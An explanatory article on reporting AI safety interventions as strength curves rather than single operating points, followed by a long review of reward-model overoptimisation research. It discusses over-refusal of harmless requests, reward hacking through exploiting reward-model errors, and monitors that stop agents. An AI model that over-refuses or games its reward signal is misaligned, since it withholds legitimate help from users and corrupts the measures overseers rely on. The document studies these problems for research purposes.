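# Reporting safety interventions as strength curves rather than single operating points

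## What is the strength of a safety intervention, and what is an operating point?

A safety intervention is any change developers make to an AI model, or to the system around it, to reduce harmful or unwanted behaviour. Some interventions change the model itself, such as training it on examples of refusals or adding a penalty during training that keeps it close to an earlier version. Others act on the model's inputs or outputs, such as a separate classifier that blocks dangerous requests before they reach the model. Most interventions have a setting, called the strength parameter, that controls how strongly they are applied. Someone has to choose its value before the intervention can be run or measured.

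The choice of operating point matters because a stronger setting usually increases both the benefit and the side effects. The most familiar side effect is over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives a well-known example from 2023 in which a user asks how to kill a Linux process (stop a running program) and the chatbot declines on the grounds that it is wrong to harm living beings. Lambert attributes such failures partly to training and partly to deployment settings, such as the instructions an operator places before the conversation.

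A measured result therefore describes the intervention at one strength setting. An operating point is one value of the strength parameter together with the benefit and drawbacks researchers measured at that value.

### Five strength parameters

Five settings come up again and again in this research.

- The weight of a KL penalty fixes how much a model loses, during training, for drifting away from the version it started as; a larger weight is stronger.
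- In best-of-n, the system draws n answers to a request and returns the one with the highest score from an automatic grader; a larger n is stronger.
- A classifier's threshold is the harmfulness score at which a filter blocks a request or an answer; a lower threshold is stronger.
- A steering coefficient multiplies a vector that developers add to the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to each word) in order to change its behaviour; a larger coefficient is stronger.
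- The amount of refusal training is the number of training steps, or the share of training examples, that teach the model to decline; more is stronger.

The KL penalty needs some vocabulary. A reward model, in the sense of Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, is a model trained to predict which of two answers a human will prefer. The language model under training goes by the name of policy: for each prompt, it is a probability distribution over possible answers. Developers train the policy to raise its reward-model score. Reward models have errors, though, and a policy that maximises the score alone may exploit them, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty, so that training maximises the average of

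r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is the prompt, y the answer, r the reward model's score, π the policy, π_ref a frozen reference copy (often the model as it stood before this stage of training) and β the weight of the penalty.

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Researchers compute it by drawing answers from the new policy, dividing each answer's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one, taking the logarithm, and averaging the results. Two identical policies have a divergence of zero. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Suppose the original model refuses a prompt half the time, the changed model refuses it nine times in ten, and we count only refusing and answering as outcomes. The divergence is then 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. Best-of-n doesn't change the model's weights, but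 picking the top answer changes which answers users see, so researchers can measure a KL divergence there too, as Lambert points out.

Making these two settings stronger has opposite effects on optimisation. A heavier KL penalty limits how much the policy optimises the reward model's score, whereas a larger n optimises that score harder. Whether a stronger setting is also safer has to be measured in each case.

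Thresholds are easy to misread because a lower number means a stricter filter. *Reading, Not Manipulating* (2026) tests a detector of unsafe requests for models that take images as well as text. In its tests, a higher threshold reduced false refusals but let more unsafe requests through. Developers can change the threshold without retraining anything, so it is one of the easiest settings to measure over a range.

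*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) defines steering as h ← h + αv, where h is the model's internal representation at one layer, v is the steering vector and α is the coefficient. The vector v is the average representation over a set of prompts that show the wanted quality, such as safe prompts, minus the average over malicious ones. The intended behaviour does not appear if α is too small, and the model's general performance collapses if α is too large.

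Refusal training is the hardest of the five interventions to reduce to a single number, because developers can change the number of steps, the mix of examples or the training objective. It can also act very fast. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna, 2026) reports that when five Arabic-capable models were trained only on refusals, three of them were refusing more than 80% of harmless prompts within ten steps.

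These settings share no unit. A β of 0.1 can't be equated in strength with a threshold of 0.5 or a steering coefficient of 4, and "medium" for one method is unrelated to "medium" for another. Researchers therefore can't really compare two methods at equal strength, but they can compare the effects of the settings.

### Curves, dominance and the Pareto frontier

Researchers who measure an intervention at several settings can plot the results in two ways. A strength curve puts the strength parameter on the horizontal axis and shows how the benefit and the unwanted effects change as it rises, so readers can easily see where the benefit levels off or the unwanted effects start to rise sharply. A trade-off curve plots the benefit against the unwanted effects, with strength varying along the line. It doesn't show the setting, but readers can use it to compare methods with quite different settings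 on the same axes.

One operating point dominates another when it is at least as good on every measure and strictly better on at least one. The points that no other available point dominates form the Pareto frontier, and only these are worth choosing. Zbib and colleagues use the term "tested frontier", which is a useful caution because a frontier covers only the settings somebody ran, and an untried setting may beat it. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, a guide for engineering and computer science students, recommends reporting frontiers rather than one point per method, because doing so addresses the suspicion that the researchers picked a flattering setting and lets readers apply their own constraints.

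### An invented example

Take two made-up methods, A and B, each run at three strengths. Lower is better in every column.

| Strength | A: harmful requests answered | A: harmless requests refused | B: harmful requests answered | B: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30% | 1% | 22% | 2% |
| Middle | 12% | 5% | 10% | 4% |
| High | 4% | 20% | 6% | 9% |

Researchers who run A at high strength and B at low strength will report that A is safer, since A answers 4% of harmful requests and B answers 22%. A second team runs A at middle strength and B at high strength, finds that A answers 12% and B answers 6%, and reports that B is safer. Neither team has made a measurement error. Judged only by harmful requests answered, A is safer in four of the nine possible pairings of their settings, and B is safer in the other five.

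Comparing refusals of harmless requests resolves part of this. B-middle dominates A-middle, with fewer harmful answers (10% against 12%) and fewer refusals (4% against 5%). In each of the other eight pairs, one method has fewer harmful answers but more refusals. B does not dominate A overall, because only A gets harmful answers down to 4% or, at a different strength, refusals down to 1%. An operator willing to refuse a fifth of harmless requests to reach that 4% therefore has to use A. B might do better at a strength higher than any tested.

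### Moving along the curve and moving the curve

Suppose the second team writes that B cut harmful answers from 12% to 6%. This could mean two quite different things. B may have moved the model along a trade-off that A already offered, with fewer harmful answers but more refusals, as happens when A goes from middle to high. Or B may have improved the trade-off, so that the model gives fewer harmful answers at the same level of refusals.

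Anyone who can change the setting can move along the curve, and at the far end a model that refuses everything answers no harmful requests. Gao and colleagues found something similar with the KL penalty, whose effect on true quality in their experiments resembled that of stopping training earlier. When people call a method better, they normally mean that it improves the trade-off.

With all six points, the second team could have told which it was. On a straight line between A-middle and A-high, A would answer roughly 10% of harmful requests at 9% refusals, while B-high answers 6%. So B did improve the trade-off in that region, but the two points the team measured (12% of harmful requests answered at 5% refusals for A, 6% at 9% for B) look as if B only exchanged more refusals for fewer harmful answers.

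Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, put Jev, a model that returns a probability for a question the developer specifies, in front of a small language model. They tested it on 720 prompts labelled harmful and 250 harmless ones. Without a filter, the language model answered 73.2% of the harmful prompts and refused 1.2% of the harmless ones. A simple gate, which blocked any prompt that Jev scored at 0.50 or above, reduced harmful prompts answered to 2.4% but raised harmless prompts refused to 10.8%. A tiered gate blocked prompts scored at 0.90 or above and admitted those below 0.30. For scores in between, the language model wrote an answer and Jev then checked it. With the tiered gate, the system answered 5.6% of the harmful prompts and refused 4.0% of the harmless ones.

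Neither gate dominates at those settings, and the comparison doesn't show that checking answers is a good way to reduce over-refusal, because the simple gate can reach the same low refusal rate without it. When Cognetti and Krishnamachari raised the simple gate's threshold to 0.765, it refused 4.0% of harmless prompts, the same as the tiered gate, and answered fewer harmful ones, at 4.6%. With its own thresholds retuned, the tiered gate reached 3.9%, a small gain on the prompts used for tuning. On held-out prompts, with both gates tuned to a looser refusal limit, the two tied, and the tuned tiered gate no longer used its second check.

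These differences are small, as one percentage point of harmful answers is about seven prompts. "Answered" is also a rough measure, since it means only that the answer got through and a keyword check found no refusal. A co-author read 40 such answers from the unfiltered model and found 34 to be harmful.

In *StepSafe*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) study monitors that watch an AI agent at work and stop it before it does harm. A monitor that catches more violations may be better, or it may just interrupt more. To test this, they trained a second version of their monitor with a larger reward for letting harmless steps go ahead. This moved the monitor along its curve, raising missed violations from 27.6% to 32.4% and the share of safe tasks left uninterrupted from 80.0% to 84.3%. StepGuard, the strongest open rival, missed 32.7% of violations and left 78.5% of safe tasks uninterrupted. The second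 version therefore offered a better trade-off, since it missed nearly the same share of violations but left 5.8 percentage points more of the safe tasks uninterrupted. The default version already beat StepGuard on both measures, so the extra run mostly showed how large the gain was. StepGuard was tested at only one setting, so the shape of its curve is unknown.

One point per method can be enough when one point dominates the other. Suppose that every increase in A's strength lowers harmful answers and raises refusals. Then every setting of A stronger than middle refuses more than 5% of harmless requests, and every weaker one answers more than 12% of harmful requests. B-middle beats both figures, so it cannot lie on A's curve. This single pair of points therefore shows that B has a better trade-off, at least in that region.

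The argument fails when a method's settings do not behave so regularly. *Refusing Intent, Not Form* (2026) varied the margin, a setting in its refusal-training objective. Over-refusal was 29.3% at a margin of 2.5, fell to 17.4% at 5, then rose to 49.4% at 7.5 and 61.3% at 10. A rival method that dominated the model trained at 2.5 might have done so only because that margin was a poor choice. The tiered Jev gate is a similar case because it has three thresholds to set. One retuned combination dominated the original setting, answering 3.8% of harmful prompts instead of 5.6%, with refusals unchanged at 4.0%.

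The claim to test is that when a report gives only one operating point per method, readers often cannot tell whether a method improved a trade-off or just moved along it. How often this happens depends on the shape of the curves, which varies by type of intervention.

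## What happens to true quality as a model is optimised harder against a reward model?

The best-known curve is the one for optimisation against a reward model. Gao and colleagues measured it in 2022, and later papers on the subject still compare their own plots with it.

True quality ordinarily means how good people think the answers are. Plotting it as a curve is expensive because it takes enough human labels to show small changes at many strengths of optimisation. Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), whose scores defined true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. The smaller models are proxies for the gold model.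 Like reward models in practice, they learned from a limited set of labels and make mistakes.

The small model's score for each answer is then the proxy reward, which the optimisation pushes up, and the large model's score is the gold reward, which stands for true quality.

The team optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy in two ways, best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning updates the policy's weights over many steps to make answers with high proxy reward more likely. In nearly all the reinforcement learning runs, they set the KL penalty to zero, so strength was the length of training. They also rescaled the scores so that one unit of gold reward is one standard deviation of the gold scores and the starting policy averages zero.

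Proxy reward went on rising as they optimised harder. Gold reward rose, reached a peak and then fell. Optimising past that peak is overoptimisation.

The pattern is an average over many prompts, and a single prompt can look quite different. One prompt was a riddle asking what is full of holes but still holds water. From ten draws, a proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge", which had a gold reward of 0.48. From 100 draws, and again from 1,000, it picked an answer about a tornado. The proxy scored that answer 0.90 and the sponge 0.23, but the tornado answer's gold reward was −0.34. From 30,000 draws it picked a description of a pothole, whose gold reward of 0.55 was the highest of all. Judged on this riddle alone, best-of-n could seem to help or hurt, depending on which numbers of draws were compared.

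### KL divergence as the measure of strength

Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. For best-of-n they calculated the divergence from a formula:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

We can derive the KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and the original model by ranking all the answers the model might give to a prompt by proxy reward and giving each a percentile u between 0 and 1. One random answer is equally likely to land at any percentile, while the best of n lands at u with density n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density over the answers best-of-n returns, which is ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. The average of ln u is −1/n, so the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

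It gives 0.64 nats at n = 4, 1.84 at n = 16 and 5.91 at n = 1,000. The value grows logarithmically with n, so 60,000 draws give only about 10 nats.

The derivation treats every draw as a different answer. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound on the divergence. In its counterexample, a model has two equally likely answers and the reward model prefers one of them. Best-of-n returns the other answer with probability 1/2ⁿ, and the divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The true divergence is 0.46 nats at n = 4, where the formula gives 0.64, and 0.69 nats at n = 1,000, where the formula gives 5.91.

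The error is small when repeated answers are rare. If no single answer has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For long free-form answers δ is tiny, because any exact wording is very improbable, but for stock answers it can be large. If a model gives the same one-line refusal to a prompt half the time, and the reward model ranks that refusal top, the true divergence levels off near 0.69 nats however many answers the system draws. Beirami and colleagues offer a better estimator, based on the probability of the answer that best-of-n returns. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extended the bound to other measures of divergence.

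Overstating the KL divergence stretches the horizontal axis of a best-of-n curve but doesn't change the gold reward at any given n, so two reward models compared at equal n keep their order. The error is more likely to distort comparisons between best-of-n and other methods, and Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare the two methods they tested.

### The two fitted curves and their peaks

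For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues found that gold reward R follows

R = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning

R = d(α − β ln d)

The coefficients α and β are fitted to the data. Roughly, α describes how fast gold reward rises at first, and β describes how strongly further optimisation reduces the gain. This β is unrelated to the weight of a KL penalty.

For best-of-n, true quality peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. This happens at d = α/2β, where the gain over the starting policy is α²/4β. (A figure caption in the paper labels α/2β as the maximum score, but it is the position of the maximum.) At d = α/β, twice as far out as the peak, the answers are no better than the starting policy's.

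For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β ln d − β. It reaches zero at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold reward is β·exp(α/β − 1). The peak's position is very sensitive to the coefficients because it depends exponentially on α/β. If α/β rises from 2 to 3, the peak moves from 7.4 nats to 55. In the best-of-n formula, the same change moves it from 1 nat to 2.25. The reinforcement learning formula also has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right near the start of training. Gao and colleagues tried forms without that defect, but these extrapolated worse or needed an extra coefficient.

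A curve with two free coefficients will fit many sets of points, so predicting new results is a better test. The team chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the formula predicted the new results well. This is good evidence, though the extrapolation is smaller than the sixtyfold increase in n suggests, since d grows only from 2.4 to 3.2. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the early part of each curve and compared the extrapolation with the rest. This is a weaker test because they had already seen the full curves when they chose the formula.

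They had no such success with proxy reward, which grows roughly linearly with d, but not closely enough for a linear fit to predict it. Developers can see proxy reward during optimisation, and it keeps rising after gold reward starts to fall.

### Two invented reward models

Suppose a developer has two reward models for best-of-n. A has α = 1 and β = 0.25, and B has α = 0.8 and β = 0.1. These numbers are made up, and the gold rewards follow from the best-of-n formula.

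| n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold reward with A | Gold reward with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 4.02 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 | 1.35 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 | 1.53 |

A is better at n = 4, the two tie at n = 16, and B is far better at n = 1,000. The curves cross at d = 4/3, or about 15 draws. A paper that tested only one value of n could therefore recommend either A or B, depending on which value it tested.

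Part of B's lead at n = 1,000 comes from running A past its peak at about 150 draws. Stopping A there would raise its true quality from 0.95 to 1.00, still well below B's 1.35. At 60,000 draws, A's quality is almost back to its level at four draws, despite using 15,000 times the computation. B peaks at 16 nats, or about 24 million draws per request, so it keeps improving over any practical number of draws.

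None of this makes B the right choice for everyone. An operator who can afford four draws per request should use A.

### What moves the peak

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger reward models had smaller values of β, so true quality peaked later and higher. Both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's size. For reinforcement learning, a single α fit every size and only β changed. Measurements on a few small reward models could therefore predict the peak for a larger one.

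More labels also helped up to a point, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference to gold reward, while training once on 8,000 improved it considerably.

The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because its answers were better to begin with, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

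Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the coefficients depend on the amount of data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found one for how the height of the peak depends on it. They trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter gold model, then ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The highest gold reward each proxy reached at any n grew in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. With noise-free labels, this fit explained 97 to 99% of the variation. For the smallest proxy, a fit to ln M was nearly as good.

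Such growth is slow. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln M) only from 2.5 to 3.6.

Aouad and colleagues also derived the early part of the curve. If gold rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, no policy within K nats of the starting one can gain more than σ√(2K) on average. Gao and colleagues saw the same square-root rise, and the limit means that α cannot exceed about 1.4 in their units. A second limit, set by the number of comparisons, holds however large K becomes. Together the limits form a ceiling that rises and then flattens. They don't show how far quality might fall, and the fitted law covers only the peaks.

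Developers can also collect new labels during training and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues applied their formula to a run that covers the same total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If the coefficients stay constant and distances add up, the final gold reward is βd ln k higher than with a single round. Going from one round to two adds 0.69βd, from two to three adds 0.41βd, and from three to four adds 0.29βd. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds in simulation, again with a gold reward model. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round, and the improvement began to level off after three rounds, which is compatible with a logarithm.

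### What the gold model leaves out

The main weakness of the 2022 experiment is the gold model. In real use, there is a gap between the reward model and the labels people give, and another between those labels and what people want, since a labeller may prefer an answer that only looks right. Gao and colleagues' setup includes only the first gap, as they acknowledge, so real overoptimisation could be worse than their curves suggest.

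The gold model and the proxies were also the same kind of model, so they may have made some of the same errors. An answer that both overrate gets a higher gold reward than it deserves. The gold labels had no noise, whereas human labellers disagree with each other and with themselves. All of the main results come from one set of prompts and mostly default training settings, though the team saw similar-looking curves in a second environment. The team also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and advised caution in extrapolating to models that could.

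### Training on preferences without a reward model

Many developers now skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the preference pairs. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference copy. A weight in the training objective serves the same purpose as the KL penalty, and a smaller weight lets the policy drift further from the reference copy. DPO always rewards a wider margin between the two answers. Of its variants, SLiC stops rewarding a wider margin once it reaches a set size, and IPO penalises going beyond that size.

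*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether overoptimisation occurs even without a reward model to exploit. It compared all three methods at seven values of the weight and three model sizes (1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters). The models summarised Reddit posts, and the paper measured quality as the share of 256 test posts on which OpenAI's GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

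Win rates followed the same hump, rising and then falling as the KL divergence grew. The smallest model drifted furthest and began to overoptimise almost at once, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. DPO and SLiC also produced a hump with another model, Gemma2-2b, on a dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness.

Training time was a second strength parameter. Runs with a wide KL budget (a small KL weight) did best after about 25% of one pass through the data, then got worse as the KL divergence kept growing. A researcher who trains for the customary full pass and tests only the final model will therefore measure these runs after their peak. If two methods peak at different times, the comparison between them depends on when training stops.

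Rafailov and colleagues fitted the reinforcement learning formula to their win rates, and it had half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The data therefore support a rise and then a fall in win rate, but don't show which formula describes it better. With 256 posts, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about plus or minus six percentage points, so small differences near the peak could easily be sampling error.

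One of their comparisons shows how a sensible correction can look bad at the wrong setting. Preference data tend to favour long answers, so models trained with DPO grow wordier. Length regularisation adds a term to the objective to counteract this. With the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the length-regularised version won more often than standard DPO once the judging allowed for length, but it did worse on plain win rate at low KL divergence. The correction changed the frontier between win rate and divergence, but it did not remove the hump and may have made overoptimisation worse. A single point at low KL divergence would show only the loss in win rate.

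### Measurements on newer models

True quality has also risen and then fallen in newer models, though not in every run, and some experiments end before any fall appears. This general pattern has broader support than the two formulas, because researchers have plotted new curves more often than they have refitted the formulas.

The most useful new evidence comes from *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026), which used problems with known answers and measured true quality as the share answered correctly. The paper sampled up to 512 answers per problem from Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, and used a general-purpose reward model to select one. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 answers per problem. On BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Because correctness was not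 judged by a gold model, blind spots shared between a proxy and a gold model cannot explain these drops.

Yu and colleagues also tested a remedy that lowers the score of answers unlike those the model typically gives. Combined with the reward model, it reached 81.1% on GSM8K at n = 512, a gain of 9.6 points. With each method at its own best n, the gain was 3.3 points (82.6% against 79.3%). On BigBench-Hard, the gain was 9.3 points at n = 512 and 1.2 points with each method at its best n. Most of the improvement at n = 512 therefore comes from avoiding damage that a developer could also avoid by drawing fewer answers. The remedy is still useful, because finding the best n requires correct answers to check against, and a method that is safe at any n removes the need to find it.

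Two papers that propose new reward models show similar curves under a gold model. In *APLOT* (2025), which used Qwen 2.5 models, the gold score levelled off or declined beyond 2 nats of KL divergence for several existing reward models, but kept rising across the whole range for the new one. By the best-of-n formula, 2 nats is about 19 draws, so a test that stopped at n = 16 would have missed the difference. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three reward models with up to 405 draws from Gemma models. The standard reward model produced the highest proxy reward and the lowest gold reward.

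The evidence from training runs is more mixed. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports the same rise and fall for models trained by reinforcement learning on legal reasoning, but the decline was partly due to the policy switching to a different kind of output, rather than only a loss of ability.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies to write stories, using language models as judges in place of ordinary reward models. A gold judge with 32 billion parameters rated the results on an Elo scale, the system used to rank chess players. One policy was trained against a judge that had been specially trained for the task and that reasoned in writing before each verdict. The policy's rating rose to 803, then fell to 501 by step 460, the last checkpoint. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means the earlier version would win about 85% of comparisons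 with the later one. A policy trained against the same kind of judge without the special training was rated 542 at step 460. Training the judge therefore appears harmful at the last checkpoint, even though it produced the higher peak.

Accuracy on a fixed test set also did not show which judge to use. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on such a test at every size, but policies trained against judges that answered directly had the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. The direct-answer policies also lost less after their peak, falling by an average of 60 points by the end, compared with 130 for the others. These rankings depend on the gold judge, which also answered directly. A different judge preferred the direct-answer policies' stories in 42 of 80 pairs, close to an even split.

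Raychev and colleagues varied the KL weight and found no peak in story quality. They tried five values from 0.1 down to 0.002, and the lowest gave the best stories, with a top rating of 1,122 against 357 for the highest. The best run had drifted by less than 1 nat, on a rough measurement, so the experiment may cover only the rising side of the curve. The best weight is probably 0.002 or lower, but the experiment doesn't establish its exact value.

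In robotics, the average result can show a different trend from individual tasks. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, had a robot-control model propose up to 75 short sequences of movements and used a simulator with deliberate errors to pick the best. Over all 60 test cases, going from one proposal to 75 still raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0%. With an error-free simulator, the share rose to 49.8%.

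In some groups of tasks, performance clearly rose and then fell as the number of proposals increased. On the hardest tasks involving simulated human hands, with one type of simulator error, safe completion fell from 82% at 30 proposals to 70% at 75, and safety violations rose from 10% to 18%. Khattar and colleagues chose these examples because they showed the effect strongly, and each figure comes from 50 attempts, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

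Their count of individual decisions is more reliable. They replayed one set of saved decisions under a rule that discarded every movement the simulator predicted to be unsafe. The rule still picked an unsafe movement 95 times when it had five proposals to choose from, and 161 times when it had 75. The simulator had predicted no violation in any of these cases, so a stricter rule based on the same predictions would not have caught them.

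## Must quality peak and then fall?

True quality doesn't have to fall. In the simplest account of an imperfect reward model, the proxy reward is the gold reward plus random noise that is independent of it. Harder optimisation then always improves the answers, though by less than the rise in proxy reward.

Gao and colleagues worked out what follows when the gold reward X and the noise Z both have normal distributions. If both average zero, an answer with proxy reward p has an expected gold reward of

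p · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

where Var is the variance. With equal variances, half of any proxy gain is real. Measured in standard deviations of the gold reward, the best of 10 answers then has an average proxy reward of 2.18 and an average gold reward of 1.09. For the best of 1,000, the figures are 4.58 and 2.29. The gap between proxy and gold has doubled, but the answers have kept improving, so a widening gap alone is not evidence of overoptimisation.

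The declines researchers have measured therefore need another explanation. Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, covers several mechanisms. Gao and colleagues use a 2018 classification of these mechanisms by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant.

- Regressional Goodhart is the noise model above, in which picking high scores also picks lucky errors.
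- Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation reaches answers unlike those the reward model learned from. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may go on rewarding length after extra text has stopped helping.
- Causal Goodhart occurs when the reward model relies on a feature that accompanies quality without producing it. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative.
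- Adversarial Goodhart occurs when the policy actively manipulates the reward model.

Gao and colleagues attribute the falls they saw mainly to extremal Goodhart, and expect causal Goodhart to look much like noise in their setup. Their evidence is indirect. Quality fell less steeply with larger reward models, as we'd expect if those models handle unusual answers better, but no experiment separated the mechanisms.

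### Rare but very large errors

Noise alone can also cause a decline if its distribution is heavy-tailed rather than normal, meaning that the chance of exceeding a value t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. The Alignment Forum post *When is Goodhart catastrophic* explains why. Normal distributions thin out so fast that fewer than 1% of the values beyond four standard deviations are also beyond five, so a very high proxy reward most likely comes from a good answer with a moderately lucky error. When the errors are heavy-tailed and the gold reward has lighter tails, a very high proxy reward most likely comes from an ordinary answer with an enormous error.

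If errors in the reward used for selection are independent of quality, the expected gold reward can rise at first as selection gets stricter, then fall back to the starting average. It can't end up below that average, because selecting for such errors yields answers of average quality. One commenter on the post objected that a return to the starting point is hardly catastrophic. The reply was that a language model in this position would be no better aligned than before the optimisation. The best-of-n formula fitted in 2022 eventually predicts a lower reward than the starting policy's. If the formula is still accurate at that point, independent errors can't be the whole explanation.

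In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, the paper that grew out of the post, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that a KL penalty also fails when rewards are heavy-tailed. They modify the starting policy by raising the probability of a reward above t to c/t, where c is any gain we choose. Rewards above t then contribute at least c to the new average. If the rewards are heavy-tailed, the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as t grows.

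In an invented example with c = 1, the starting policy exceeds t with probability 1/t³ in the heavy-tailed case and e^(−t) in the light-tailed case.

| t | How often the new policy exceeds t | KL divergence, heavy tail (nats) | KL divergence, light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The average reward rises by about 1 or more in every row. With the heavy tail, the last policy achieves this gain by changing one answer in a thousand, which incurs almost no penalty. If the huge rewards are errors, its true quality is almost the same as the starting policy's. Such policies therefore exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues show that when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, relaxing the penalty raises true quality without limit.

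They then examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, the larger one's scores looked roughly normal. Its scores on random strings of tokens were harder to classify. An automated search for high-scoring strings found no way to gain much reward while staying close to the Llama model. A policy that used the best string 1% of the time would diverge from that model by about 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. The search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, and light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed.

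### Errors that depend on quality

If reward models have light-tailed errors, and such errors never cause a decline when they are independent of quality, then the declines seen in 2022 must involve some link between error and quality. Kwa and colleagues draw this conclusion, but allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones. A commenter on the original post had argued that independence was implausible, because a human judge who is good at rating ordinary proposals may be very bad at rating one written to manipulate them.

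A link between error and quality does not always produce a peak. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, let the gold reward and the error be jointly normal with covariance c. If a is the variance of the gold reward and b that of the error, the expected gold reward per unit of proxy reward is

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

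This is positive whenever a exceeds b. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, it is −0.25, so quality falls from the first extra draw. Under joint normality, the relation is a straight line in both cases, so quality can rise throughout or fall throughout but can't change direction.

Majka and El-Mhamdi's second case is much worse. It builds on *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024), which distinguishes a weak form of the law, where further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, where it does harm. In this case, the gold reward has an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 and a minimum of 0, and the heavy-tailed errors are largest on the worst answers. Strict selection then drives the gold reward towards 0, and does so faster when the errors have a lighter tail. The thickness of the tail is therefore a poor guide to the danger once errors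 depend on quality.

Kwa and colleagues give an example in which a more accurate reward model does worse. Gold reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model adds a random error with a standard deviation of 2 to answers whose gold reward is between −1 and 1, and scores all other answers perfectly. About one draw in 800 is a middling answer whose error lifts its proxy reward to 6 or more, while only one in a billion has a gold reward that high. However strict the selection, the average gold reward never exceeds 1. (Kwa and colleagues put the limit at 0, but it is 1, because answers at the top of the middle band need the smallest errors to score highly.) If every answer had the same random error, the average gold reward would rise without limit as selection became stricter, since excellent answers could be overrated too.

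### At most one turning point

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about the shape of the curve without assuming any particular distribution of errors. The theorem covers selection methods with a single setting. Raising the setting must always shift probability smoothly and steadily from answers with lower proxy rewards to answers with higher ones, and the true reward must be bounded. Best-of-n meets these conditions. Under them, average true reward either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point.

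Four shapes are then possible: quality rises throughout, rises and then falls, falls and then rises, or falls throughout. Despite its title, the "Inevitability of Reward Hacking" theorem by Khalaf and colleagues shows only that the curve turns at most once, so it allows quality to rise throughout.

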